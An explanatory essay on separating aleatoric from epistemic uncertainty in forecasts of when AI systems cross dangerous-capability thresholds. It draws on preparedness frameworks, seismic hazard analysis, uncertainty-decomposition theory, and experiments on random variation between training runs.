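# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Forecasts of AI Capability Thresholds

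## What a threshold forecast is, and the two kinds of uncertainty in it

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer or a regulator requires a decision or extra safeguards. These are usually abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. A threshold forecast is a probability distribution over when an AI system will first cross such a level, or over the scale of training at which it will do so. Developers and governments want these forecasts because safeguards take time to build. Some critics hold that nobody can forecast the crossings, even in principle. Judging that claim requires knowing where the uncertainty in a forecast comes from. Risk analysts have long distinguished chance in the process itself from the forecaster's ignorance of the process.

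### A threshold in use

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if no one plans to release it.

According to IT Brief New Zealand, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity, in many hardened and critical real-world systems, without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the threshold,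 the first of its models to do so. Its rival Anthropic built its own policy on the same if-then logic, under which the company should bring in stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of ability.

A forecast lets a developer act on an if-then commitment before its condition is met. In December 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI cited rising scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, a security contest in which the player must get past defences to find hidden information. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the climb to continue and said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. This served the purpose of a threshold forecast, but was one only in a loose sense because OpenAI gave no probability or date.

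According to the same article, OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its coming models might reach High for biological weapons, and ChatGPT Agent, which it released in July, reached that level. The lead time, which is the interval between a usable warning and the threshold crossing, was at most two months.

Planners can also use forecasts without an agreed number. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare such forecasts to the contingencies that defence staffs prepare for without first agreeing how likely each one is. They recommend tying plans to observable triggers, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. (The document comes from RAND, a US policy research organisation, whose researchers had language models draft most of the text and then checked and revised it.)

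### From a budget to a dated announcement

Several steps lie between a company's spending and the day it announces a crossing, and a forecaster can go wrong at every one.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, estimates that computing for the largest training runs costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Investors may pull back if revenue disappoints, and a company may use its chips to serve customers or run research experiments instead. Still, growth in training compute is one of the more predictable links. The computing power behind the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and Sarma and colleagues count such trends among the inputs with real predictive signal, because they follow from the economics of hardware.

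The computing power then goes into a training run, a single execution of the process by which a model learns from data. During the run, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its parts. The random seed is the number that fixes the run's starting weights, the order of its data, or both. How much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power depends on the training method. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that methods become two to six times more efficient each year. Over three years, the low estimate compounds to a factor of 8 and the high one to a factor of 216, so a forecaster who knew the exact budget would still face that range.

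Predicting whether a training run will produce a particular ability is harder. A scaling law is a regular relationship between the inputs to training, such as the amounts of data and computing power, and the resulting performance. Scaling laws describe performance in general, but a threshold concerns one ability, which can change differently. Forecasters therefore often extrapolate a more direct measure, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave a horizon of 30 minutes at 80% success for software tasks, doubling roughly every seven months. Getting from 30 minutes to an eight-hour working day takes four doublings, or 28 months at that pace. If the true doubling time were five months, it would take 20 months, so a two-month error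 in the doubling time moves the forecast date by eight months. It is also uncertain whether an eight-hour task is the right stand-in for the threshold.

Testers then have to measure the ability. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks, usually with a numerical score. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and computation that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A score will be too high if the model's training data included the test questions, and too low if the model performs below its ability in tests or the testers put little effort into elicitation. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models all score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them.

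Even a measure that looks purely technical has this problem. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, describes OpenAI's December 2026 proposal to set limits on AI capability based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity values would be hard to compare across laboratories and that they do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI publishes, which come from its internal code.

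The last link is the announcement, and Astra shows how uncertain its timing can be. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, but stressed that it had not yet classified it (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI made the designation on 1 September, after what it described as more evidence and additional evaluations. A forecaster who had predicted August would have been wrong about the date of the designation, though perhaps not about Astra's capabilities. Between the two announcements, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself, which can change the threshold that an older forecast was about.

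The wording of a threshold can shift a forecast by decades, even when the alternatives sound similar. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later.

### Chance and ignorance

Some of these errors would shrink if the forecaster learned more, but others might not. The terms for this difference come from risk analysis. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for a die) is what remains when the forecaster knows everything in the stated model of the process, and the model attributes it to chance. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) is due to the forecaster's lack of knowledge.

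Engineers who estimate earthquake risk have argued at length over these two kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews a method that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee had proposed for such estimates. Under the committee's definitions, more data and research can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty (the engineers' spelling), which expresses the inherent variability of the phenomenon. The review panel added that the line between the two depends on the model one chooses, and it doubted that decision-makers always need to separate them. In its example, the uncertainty about a coin flip is all aleatory before the flip and all epistemic afterward, while the coin is still covered, but a rational person would bet the same way at both moments.

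The difference is that looking can resolve uncertainty about a covered coin, whereas a flip that hasn't happened yet has no result to look at. The panel accepted that knowing how each source of uncertainty affects the result helps an analyst decide which further information is worth gathering. This is the main reason the distinction matters for a threshold forecast.

### The law of total variance

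A standard identity in probability theory puts numbers on the split. Let Y be the quantity to forecast, and let θ (theta) stand for the facts about the process that the forecaster does not know. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|θ)] + Var(E[Y|θ])

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and E is the average. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which is how much Y would still vary if the forecaster knew θ, averaged over the possible values of θ. The second term is the epistemic part, which is how much the best prediction of Y varies across those values.

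Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.1 or 0.9. Somebody picked between them with equal chance and did not say which. Let Y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

- The overall chance of heads is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- If the bias is 0.1, the variance of a flip is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If it is 0.9, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The average is 0.09, the aleatoric part.
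- The best predictions under the two biases are 0.1 and 0.9. Each lies 0.4 from the mean of 0.5, so their variance is 0.4² = 0.16, the epistemic part.

The two parts add up to the total of 0.25, and nearly two thirds of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which coin it is. If the forecaster flips the coin once before predicting the next flip and it lands heads, then by Bayes' rule the probability that this is the 0.9 coin rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the epistemic part falls from 0.16 to 0.0576. The aleatoric part stays at 0.09, and would still be 0.09 after a thousand flips. More evidence doesn't always reduce the epistemic part, however. If a second flip lands tails, it returns to 0.16.

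For a threshold, Y could be 1 if the next training run produces a model that crosses it and 0 if not, and θ could include whether a new training method works as well as its inventors hope. The law also holds for dates, with the variance in squared months. A forecast of 50% doesn't show how much of the variance is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. Somebody who knows a coin is fair gives heads a 50% chance, and the variance of 0.25 is all aleatoric. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, somebody with no idea which also gives 50%, but the variance is all epistemic because one look at the coin would remove it.

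The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the two biases are equally likely. The assumption holds in the example because someone chose between them with equal probability. In a forecast about AI, the weights on θ are often a judgement. A forecaster who started with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on a hunch would report the same epistemic variance, 0.0576, as one who arrived at those weights by flipping the coin.

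Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, presses this objection with the example of a six-sided die of which three faces have been seen, one with a star and two blank. The visible faces alone suggest a one-in-three chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, because any of the three unseen faces might also have a star. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility, and treats the gap between them as a measure of ignorance that a single probability hides. He thinks ignorance dominates in AI risk. His main subject is catastrophe, which has no record of past cases, whereas threshold crossings have a short one, so the argument applies only partly to them. It is still a reason to ask where the weights came from before trusting a neat division of the variance.

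### Four meanings of "unforecastable in principle"

Doubt about forecasting AI abilities extends beyond a few critics. Bengio and colleagues state that researchers "cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge", even as overall performance improves steadily. They go further in their glossary, defining emergent capabilities as ones that are hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup". But their chapter on future capabilities says that researchers disagree about how unpredictable sudden jumps in capability are, and cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will help. The chapter's example is also ambiguous, because models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, a change in elicitation that required no new training run.

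So an official synthesis written for governments contains both an admission of present ignorance and something close to a claim that forecasting has permanent limits. Someone who calls a threshold crossing unforecastable in principle could mean any of four things.

The outcome may be random. Two training runs with the same design and budget but different random seeds could end on opposite sides of the threshold, and even a forecaster who knew everything about the design couldn't predict which run would cross it. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, like the uncertainty about how a coin will land when its bias is known.

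The outcome may also be fixed but impossible to find with less computation than it takes to run the process, a property called computational irreducibility. A training run could have this property even if its seed were recorded and nothing in it were random. The forecaster would then learn the answer only when the run crossed the threshold.

A third possibility is that the forecaster lacks a measurement that somebody could provide. The right benchmark may not exist, testers may have used weak elicitation, or a laboratory may have the result but not have shared it.

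Finally, the question may be unposed, meaning that nobody has named the possible capability in a forecast or test, so nobody has given it a probability, not even a low one. The law of total variance cannot be applied here because Y has not been defined.

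## Stating what is known and what could still be observed

Suppose a forecaster said in January that a developer's next model would cross a threshold by June, and the developer announced the crossing in September. We can't tell from the dates alone whether the three-month error came from bad luck in training or from a test the forecaster could have run but didn't. To classify the error, the forecaster first has to specify five things: the quantity forecast, the precision wanted, what is already known (the information set), what could still be observed (the acquisition class) and the deadline. Changing any one of them can make aleatoric uncertainty epistemic, or remove the uncertainty altogether.

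### Five things to fix

The quantity is what the forecast predicts. The date when a model "crosses the threshold" could mean the day it first had the ability, the day testers found it, or the day the company announced it. With Astra, OpenAI made the announcement only after it had gathered more evidence.

The precision is how exact the answer has to be. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the twelve months of 2028 leaves the month very uncertain, but leaves no doubt that the threshold will be crossed before 2030. Likewise, if luck in training can move the date by a few weeks at most, it makes the exact day unpredictable but hardly affects the year.

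The information set is everything the forecaster is assumed to know when making the forecast. A developer that has finished testing a model knows the result, while an outsider still has epistemic uncertainty about it. Anyone who claims that a threshold crossing is unpredictable therefore has to specify who can't predict it.

The acquisition class is the set of further observations the forecaster is allowed or able to make. For example, an outsider can run public benchmarks on released models, but a regulator with the legal power to demand internal test results can reduce uncertainty that the outsider can't.

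The deadline is the date by which the forecast has to inform a decision. If a test takes three months and the company must decide on a release within one month, the test can't inform the decision. The uncertainty is still epistemic, since somebody could eventually remove it, but the company has to act as if it were permanent.

### A label that depends on the modeller

The structural engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller does not. Two modellers can therefore label the same uncertainty differently and both be right, if one has data that the other lacks. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend the labels as useful in practice because they show which uncertainties might shrink.

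Stafford (2015), in *Variability and Uncertainty in Empirical Ground-Motion Prediction*, applies their argument to predicting how hard an earthquake will shake the ground. Imagine a perfect formula

y = g(x, θ)

where y is the strength of the shaking, x lists every physical variable that affects it, and θ stands for the formula's coefficients. If the process is deterministic, this formula makes no errors. A real one does, for three reasons: it leaves out some of the variables, its mathematical form is only approximately right, and the measurements that go into it are imperfect. Modellers usually treat the resulting scatter as chance, although every part of it comes from something they omitted or got wrong.

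Stafford calls this apparent randomness and counts it as epistemic. He separates it from chaotic randomness, in which tiny differences in starting conditions lead to very different outcomes, and from inherent randomness, which is part of nature. He thinks the scatter in earthquake records certainly includes apparent and chaotic randomness, but he sees no hard evidence of inherent randomness.

To show how much scatter a simple model can create, Stafford fitted a series of increasingly complex formulas to 2,406 earthquake records. The simplest used only the earthquake's magnitude. He assumed that the most complex formula was correct, so any extra scatter around a simpler one was apparent randomness, which looks like chance but comes from what the formula leaves out. Adding the distance from the fault removed much of it, and so did distinguishing aftershocks from main shocks. The other refinements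 made little difference.

### Earthquake scatter that repeats

Earthquake engineers made this mistake for years, and correcting it changed their estimates. They need to know how strongly the ground at a particular site might shake over thousands of years, but hardly any site has records of many strong earthquakes. So they pooled records from many sites, mostly from a small number of well-recorded earthquakes, and fitted a curve for the average shaking at each magnitude and distance. Sites at the same distance had shaken by different amounts, and the engineers assumed that shaking at a single site would vary just as much from one earthquake to the next. Treating variation across places as variation over time is called the ergodic assumption.

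Anderson and Brune argued in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the assumption can't hold where local conditions strongly affect the shaking. The ground under a site and the rock between it and the fault stay the same from one earthquake to the next, so if they amplify the shaking once, they will do so again.

In their thought experiment, which is an extreme case, a single fault produces the same earthquake every time, and a nearby site shakes identically every time. Nobody knows how strong the shaking will be until the first earthquake, which removes all of the uncertainty. Suppose that, before any earthquake, there is a 10% chance that the shaking is too strong for a certain building. If the strength varied independently between earthquakes, the chance that at least one of twenty earthquakes would be too strong would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, but because every earthquake is the same,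 the chance is still 10%.

Anderson and Brune's evidence came from precariously balanced rocks. Brune estimated that horizontal acceleration above about 0.4 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity) could topple one such rock, about 15 km from California's San Andreas fault. Rocks like it have stood for about 10,000 years, through many earthquakes. Yet hazard maps gave shaking of 1.2 to 1.6 g near faults, recurring every 2,475 years on average. Anderson and Brune thought the best explanation was that shaking at each site roughly repeats itself, so the maps had treated too much of the scatter in shaking as chance. They acknowledged other possibilities, including that researchers had misjudged how much shaking it takes to topple a rock.

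Later models estimated the repeatable effects directly. Kuehn, Abrahamson and Walling (2018), in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis in California Using Non-Ergodic Ground-Motion Prediction Equations*, built a model with separate adjustments for the earthquake's source, the path of the waves and the site. They report that including these effects can cut the aleatory variability by about 30–40%. But the modeller must then estimate an adjustment for every combination of source and site, and each estimate has its own epistemic uncertainty.

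The new model changed the estimated hazard at sites with plenty of nearby records. At sites with few records, the average hazard stayed the same but the epistemic range grew considerably. Nobody knew more about the shaking at those sites than before, but engineers could now see that local recordings would be worth having.

A forecaster who fits one trend to the benchmark scores of many companies' models might treat the scatter around it as chance variation that applies equally to any one company's next model. Some of the scatter may instead come from lasting differences between companies, such as the quality of their training data or the effort they put into elicitation. In that case, a company's own earlier models would be a better guide to its next one than the pooled scatter.

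The mistake also affects forecasts that combine several developers. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent in ways a modeller may miss. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of crossing a threshold this year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one developer crosses is 65%. If they instead all depend on the same new training method, so that all ten cross if it works and none do if it fails, each developer still has a 10% chance, but the probability that at least one crosses is only 10%.

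Anderson and Brune wanted a stricter standard than the modeller's judgement. They counted only what changes at a site from one earthquake to the next as aleatory, and everything that repeats as epistemic, whether or not anyone has modelled it. They suspected that the aleatory standard deviation for large earthquakes was below 0.15, compared with a total of 0.43 in their worked example. Since variances add, chance would then account for at most 12% of the variance. Their standard can be absolute because they had already chosen to predict shaking at one place over time. An engineer predicting shaking at a site picked at random would have good reason to count the differences between sites as aleatory too.

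### When more data don't help

Machine-learning researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows with a small mathematical construction that this definition can fail completely.

There are two regions, 0 and 1, and a hidden value J that is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every observation in region 0 is a fair coin flip, whatever J is. Every observation in region 1 equals J. The forecaster can collect unlimited data from region 0 and has to predict an observation Y in region 1.

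Young measures uncertainty by entropy. For an outcome with two possibilities, one of which has probability p, the entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. Entropy splits in much the same way as variance. If D is the data collected so far, then on average

H(Y|D) = H(Y|J, D) + I(J; Y|D)

The term on the left is the total uncertainty about Y. H(Y|J, D) is the aleatoric part, which would remain if the forecaster knew J. I(J; Y|D) is the mutual information, or how much learning J would reduce the uncertainty about Y. Researchers commonly use it to measure epistemic uncertainty.

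- Before the forecaster has any data, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the total is 1 bit.
- Knowing J would settle Y, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is the whole bit.
- Any result in region 0 is as probable if J is 0 as if J is 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that J is 1 therefore stays at 0.5, even after a million observations, and the epistemic part stays at 1 bit.
- A single observation in region 1 reveals J, and the epistemic part falls to 0.

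All of this uncertainty is epistemic by the usual measure, but none of it is by the usual definition, because no amount of the available data reduces it. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition. An uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to an acquisition class, meaning the data that could be acquired, and the usual definition assumes that this class is more data from the same source.

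A defender could reply that epistemic uncertainty only has to be reducible by *some* data. Young accepts that most researchers would say this if asked, but points out that it already makes reducibility depend on which data are allowed. Many practical systems also follow the narrower definition and respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data of the kind they already have.

The result still holds if observations in region 1 are somewhat noisy. Suppose an observation there is 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9, depending on J. The aleatoric part is then h(0.1), or 0.469 bits, and the epistemic part is the other 0.531 bits. Ten observations from region 1 reduce the epistemic part to below 0.01 bits on average, while data from region 0 still have no effect on it.

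If a small share of the data comes from region 1, the epistemic part eventually vanishes, but this can take a very large sample. With the same probabilities, Young's formula implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic part remains as long as the expected number of observations from region 1 is no more than 0.78. For example, if each of 1,000 observations has a one in 2,000 chance of coming from region 1, the expected number is only 0.5. Whether more data would help therefore depends on how much the forecaster can collect before the deadline.

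Data from the wrong source can even increase epistemic uncertainty. In a continuous version of the construction, Young found that it rose by about a quarter as the sample grew from 2 observations to 32.

Disagreement between models is also an unreliable measure of epistemic uncertainty. Young trained groups of eight small neural networks on the noisy two-region problem and measured how much their predictions differed. The disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.531 bits. It fell because training led all eight networks to predict 50%, which is the best prediction when J is unknown. Similarly, forecasters who have studied the same benchmark results may agree closely because they all lack the same observation.

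Young replaces the two categories with three:

- Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the forecaster knew J.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data from the same source.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks only with data from a different source.

All three can occur in one capability forecast. Suppose a forecaster has thousands of results from a model on tasks that take a skilled person less than an hour, and wants to know whether the model can complete tasks that take a month. One hypothesis is that the model corrects its own mistakes over a long project and would complete 90% of such tasks. Another is that its mistakes accumulate and it would complete 10%. Both hypotheses predict the same results on short tasks.

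More short tasks would give a better estimate of the model's success rate on short tasks, so uncertainty about that rate is sample-reducible. But no number of short tasks would help the forecaster decide whether the model's success rate on month-long tasks is 90% or 10%. If the forecaster considers the two rates equally likely and the model then completes one month-long task, the probability that the rate is 90% rises from 50% to 90%. Even a forecaster who knew that the rate was 90% could not be sure whether the model would complete the next month-long task, and that uncertainty is aleatoric unless the forecaster can learn more about the task.

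This is an extreme case, since real results on short tasks probably carry some information about longer ones. It is also hard to tell when it applies. If a forecaster's uncertainty seems to have stopped shrinking, more short tasks may provide no further information, or the forecaster may still be learning very slowly. Young notes that the two would look the same in a limited sample.

### Disputes over the terms

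Other researchers doubt that the two terms are worth keeping. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought on what the terms mean and show that they contradict each other even in toy examples. In one example, a learner has narrowed the possibilities to a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails. Epistemic uncertainty is then maximal if measured by how much the remaining models disagree, but close to minimal if measured by how many remain, since only two are left. A further group measures it by how much training data lies near the case in question, which the example doesn't specify. The figure of one bit for Young's hidden value J likewise depends on measuring epistemic uncertainty by disagreement.

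The schools also disagree about how to classify the error from a model that is too simple. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains even with infinite data. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because nothing can reduce it as long as the model is a straight line, while others call it epistemic because a better model would remove it. The same question arises when a forecaster extends a straight trend line through benchmark scores. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that calling such an error aleatoric can discourage people from looking for a better model.

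They also cite experiments on a range of methods that report separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they may in effect measure the same thing.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers need more than two concepts. "Aleatoric" alone has meant the spread in the training data, the spread in the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, and a present estimate of that last quantity, all of which can differ. They propose starting from a decision, with a loss for each combination of action and outcome. Uncertainty is then the loss that the decision-maker expects from the best available action, and the reducible part is how much further data would lower it. This measure of uncertainty is the variance when the decision is to name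 a single number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy when the decision is to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic.

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit, and a crossing without it would cost 10. If the chance of a crossing is 5%, the company should wait, with an expected loss of 0.5. If it could find out in advance whether a crossing would happen, it would pay for the safeguard only when needed, and the expected loss would fall to 0.05. If the chance is 95%, the company should install the safeguard at a cost of 1, and finding out in advance would lower the expected loss only to 0.95. The entropy is the same at 5% and 95%, but perfect information is worth 0.45 at 5% and only 0.05 at 95%.

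This approach needs most of the same five items. The decision determines the quantity, the precision and usually the deadline. The reducible part depends on which data the company can still collect. The words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can then be shorthand for a calculation whose terms have already been stated.

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, conclude that "aleatoric" covers both uncertainty that is irreducible relative to a chosen model and uncertainty that is irreducible in nature. The label often depends on the model. The roll of a die is random in a simple model, but somebody with enough microscopic information could predict it. In standard quantum mechanics, however, the moment when a radioactive atom decays is random as a matter of physical law, and no richer model would make it predictable.

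The reply shows that some uncertainty is aleatoric for every possible forecaster, but it gives much less reason to think that a capability threshold is such a case. The software for a training run normally generates random numbers from a seed by a fixed rule, so they are more like the die than the atom. Haußmann and colleagues themselves count variation between training runs as epistemic, because better training methods or averaging over several runs can reduce it.

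A forecaster can also be uncertain about the probabilities of a random outcome. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, hold that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty have different sources and meanings, but their example of wind on a building involves both. Even if the wind is random, engineers have to estimate its long-term statistics from past records, so their description of the randomness is itself uncertain, and more records would reduce that uncertainty.

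### Whether the label changes a decision

Disputes over the terms matter little unless the choice of label changes what people do. In *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) tested whether it does, using a simplified model of a weld in a nuclear power plant. The weld can crack under stress, and they wanted to know the pressure at which it would fail after 60 years.

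Their simulation had two loops. The outer loop ran 3,000 times, each time drawing a value for every input they had labelled epistemic. For each of these draws, the inner loop drew 3,000 sets of values for the aleatory inputs, which gave nine million failure pressures in total. They repeated the simulation for eight cases. In seven of them, they changed only the labels and kept the probability distribution of every main input the same.

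When they pooled all nine million results, the labels made virtually no difference. They then tried a more cautious basis for a decision, averaging the failure pressure over the inner loop for each draw in the outer loop and finding the level that this average had a 95% chance of exceeding. That level differed by more than 30 megapascals between cases, about twice the plant's operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals. Much of the difference came from how they had labelled the stress that welding leaves in the metal.

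The earlier coin, with its unknown bias of 0.1 or 0.9, shows why this happens. If an analyst labels the bias aleatory, the inner loop averages over it, and the chance of heads is 0.5. If the analyst labels it epistemic, each round of the outer loop uses one bias, so the chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9. Heads could stand for a model crossing a threshold, with a developer allowed to proceed only if it is 95% confident that the chance of a crossing is below 60%. The developer would pass under the aleatory label and fail under the epistemic one, although the overall probability is 50% in both cases.

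This fits the National Academies panel's remark that a rational person would bet the same way on a coin before and after the flip. A single bet depends only on the pooled probability, but a rule that requires confidence in a probability treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently, so whoever writes the rule needs a defensible way to assign the labels. Unwin and colleagues reached the same conclusion for their reactor models. They tested possible bases for a decision rather than a decision a plant operator had faced, so their results can't show how often relabelling would change what people do in practice.

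### A form to fill in

The form below has one row for each of the five items, then four rows that sort the remaining uncertainty. The example is an invented forecast by an analyst who advises a group of hospitals on its security budget. The company's safety team would fill in several rows differently, because it can test the unreleased model.

| To fill in | Example |
|---|---|
| **Quantity:** what event or number will settle the forecast? | Whether a named company announces that one of its models has reached its highest cybersecurity level |
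| **Precision:** how exact must the answer be? | Yes or no, by 30 June 2027 |
| **Information set:** what does the forecaster know now? | Public benchmark scores and company reports up to 1 January 2027 |
| **Acquisition class:** what else can the forecaster observe? | New public scores, and the analyst's own tests of released models, including a few long tasks |
| **Deadline:** when must the forecast inform a decision? | 31 March 2027, when the hospitals set their budget |
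| What would more of the same data reduce? | Uncertainty about the recent trend in public scores |
| What would only a different kind of observation reduce? | Uncertainty about whether released models can carry out a long attack without help |
| What could somebody else find out, or the forecaster find out too late? | How the company's unreleased model performs in internal tests |
| What does the stated model leave to chance? | Differences between training runs with the same design and budget |

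## Testing for chance differences between training runs

"Unforecastable in principle" can mean that the outcome is random. Training runs with the same design, data and budget would then end on opposite sides of a threshold, depending only on the random seed.

There is some reason to expect such cases, because training starts from random weights and small early differences can grow. One model may learn a useful internal pattern that further training strengthens, while another learns a cruder rule that works nearly as well on its training data. Georgii, Nakajima and colleagues argue in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* that tiny rounding errors, amplified by the chaotic dynamics of neural networks, make the behaviour of language models unpredictable and unrepeatable. If so, even recording the seed would not make an outcome reproducible.

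To test for chance differences between training runs, researchers repeat a run with many random seeds and compare the results. The seed doesn't matter to the forecast if every run ends on the same side of the threshold. If some runs reach the threshold and others don't, the seed does matter, at least to a forecaster whose model of the training process leaves it out.

### Two clusters of outcomes

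In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran this test on small models trained to count or add, using 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, so a model could pass only if it had learned a general method. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that mostly succeeded and those that mostly failed.

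Chance differences between runs matter for trend lines because researchers usually train only one model at each size. Using the same data and settings, Zhao and colleagues got a smooth improvement with model size from one seed and a sudden jump from another. Across all their runs, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually. A jump in a single series of models can therefore mean that the latest run landed in the upper cluster and the one before it in the lower.

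In the addition task, chance affected whether a run was highly successful only in larger models. Highly successful runs appeared only in models with at least three layers, or at least two attention heads in each layer. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier parts of a text the model draws on. For smaller models, a forecaster could have predicted failure with confidence.

Zhao and colleagues then turned to language models and MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took an already trained model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture.

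When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the 80 models scored close to zero. At 10% the models split into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or higher. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. The larger 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 consistently scored that well when MMLU questions made up only 10% of the data.

Guessing among four options gives 25% on average. A model near zero scored below that because it had failed to produce answers in the required form. Much of the split therefore came from whether a model had learned the answer format, which is far simpler than the abilities that thresholds describe.

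Some researchers attribute sudden jumps to the choice of metric, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss, which falls smoothly as a model gives more probability to the correct answer, and the clusters remained. For the smaller Qwen2.5 model at 10%, they applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results lies from the closest distribution with a single peak. The p-value was below 0.001, meaning that results drawn from a single-peaked distribution would rarely look so divided. The distribution of the models' ordinary training loss had one smooth peak, so a developer watching only that loss would have seen 80 similar runs.

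Larger models' scores don't always vary less between training runs. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn English statements into questions. The three-layer models' scores formed a single cluster at about 70% accuracy. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned a different rule that also fit the question examples in their training data.

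### The same ability at different times

A run that lacks an ability at one point in training may gain it later. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when this happens. They used Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout training. They studied five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

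In one task, the model was given a sequence ending in 9, then the same sequence without the 9, and had to supply the missing number. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, and the others learned it abruptly at different points in training. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models solved the task, and larger models learned it earlier on average. For this task, the seed affected whether a small model succeeded, but for larger models it affected only how early in training they succeeded.

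Baherwani and colleagues also identified what the models lacked before the jump. When they took the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, this recovered most of the ability. The random element was therefore how long the models took to learn a few specific patterns, which suggests that monitoring those patterns might help predict the jump.

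Baherwani and colleagues timed the jump on a single test item and report that different items of the same task gave different times, so its exact date needs some caution. A threshold that covered many items would have a less sudden onset.

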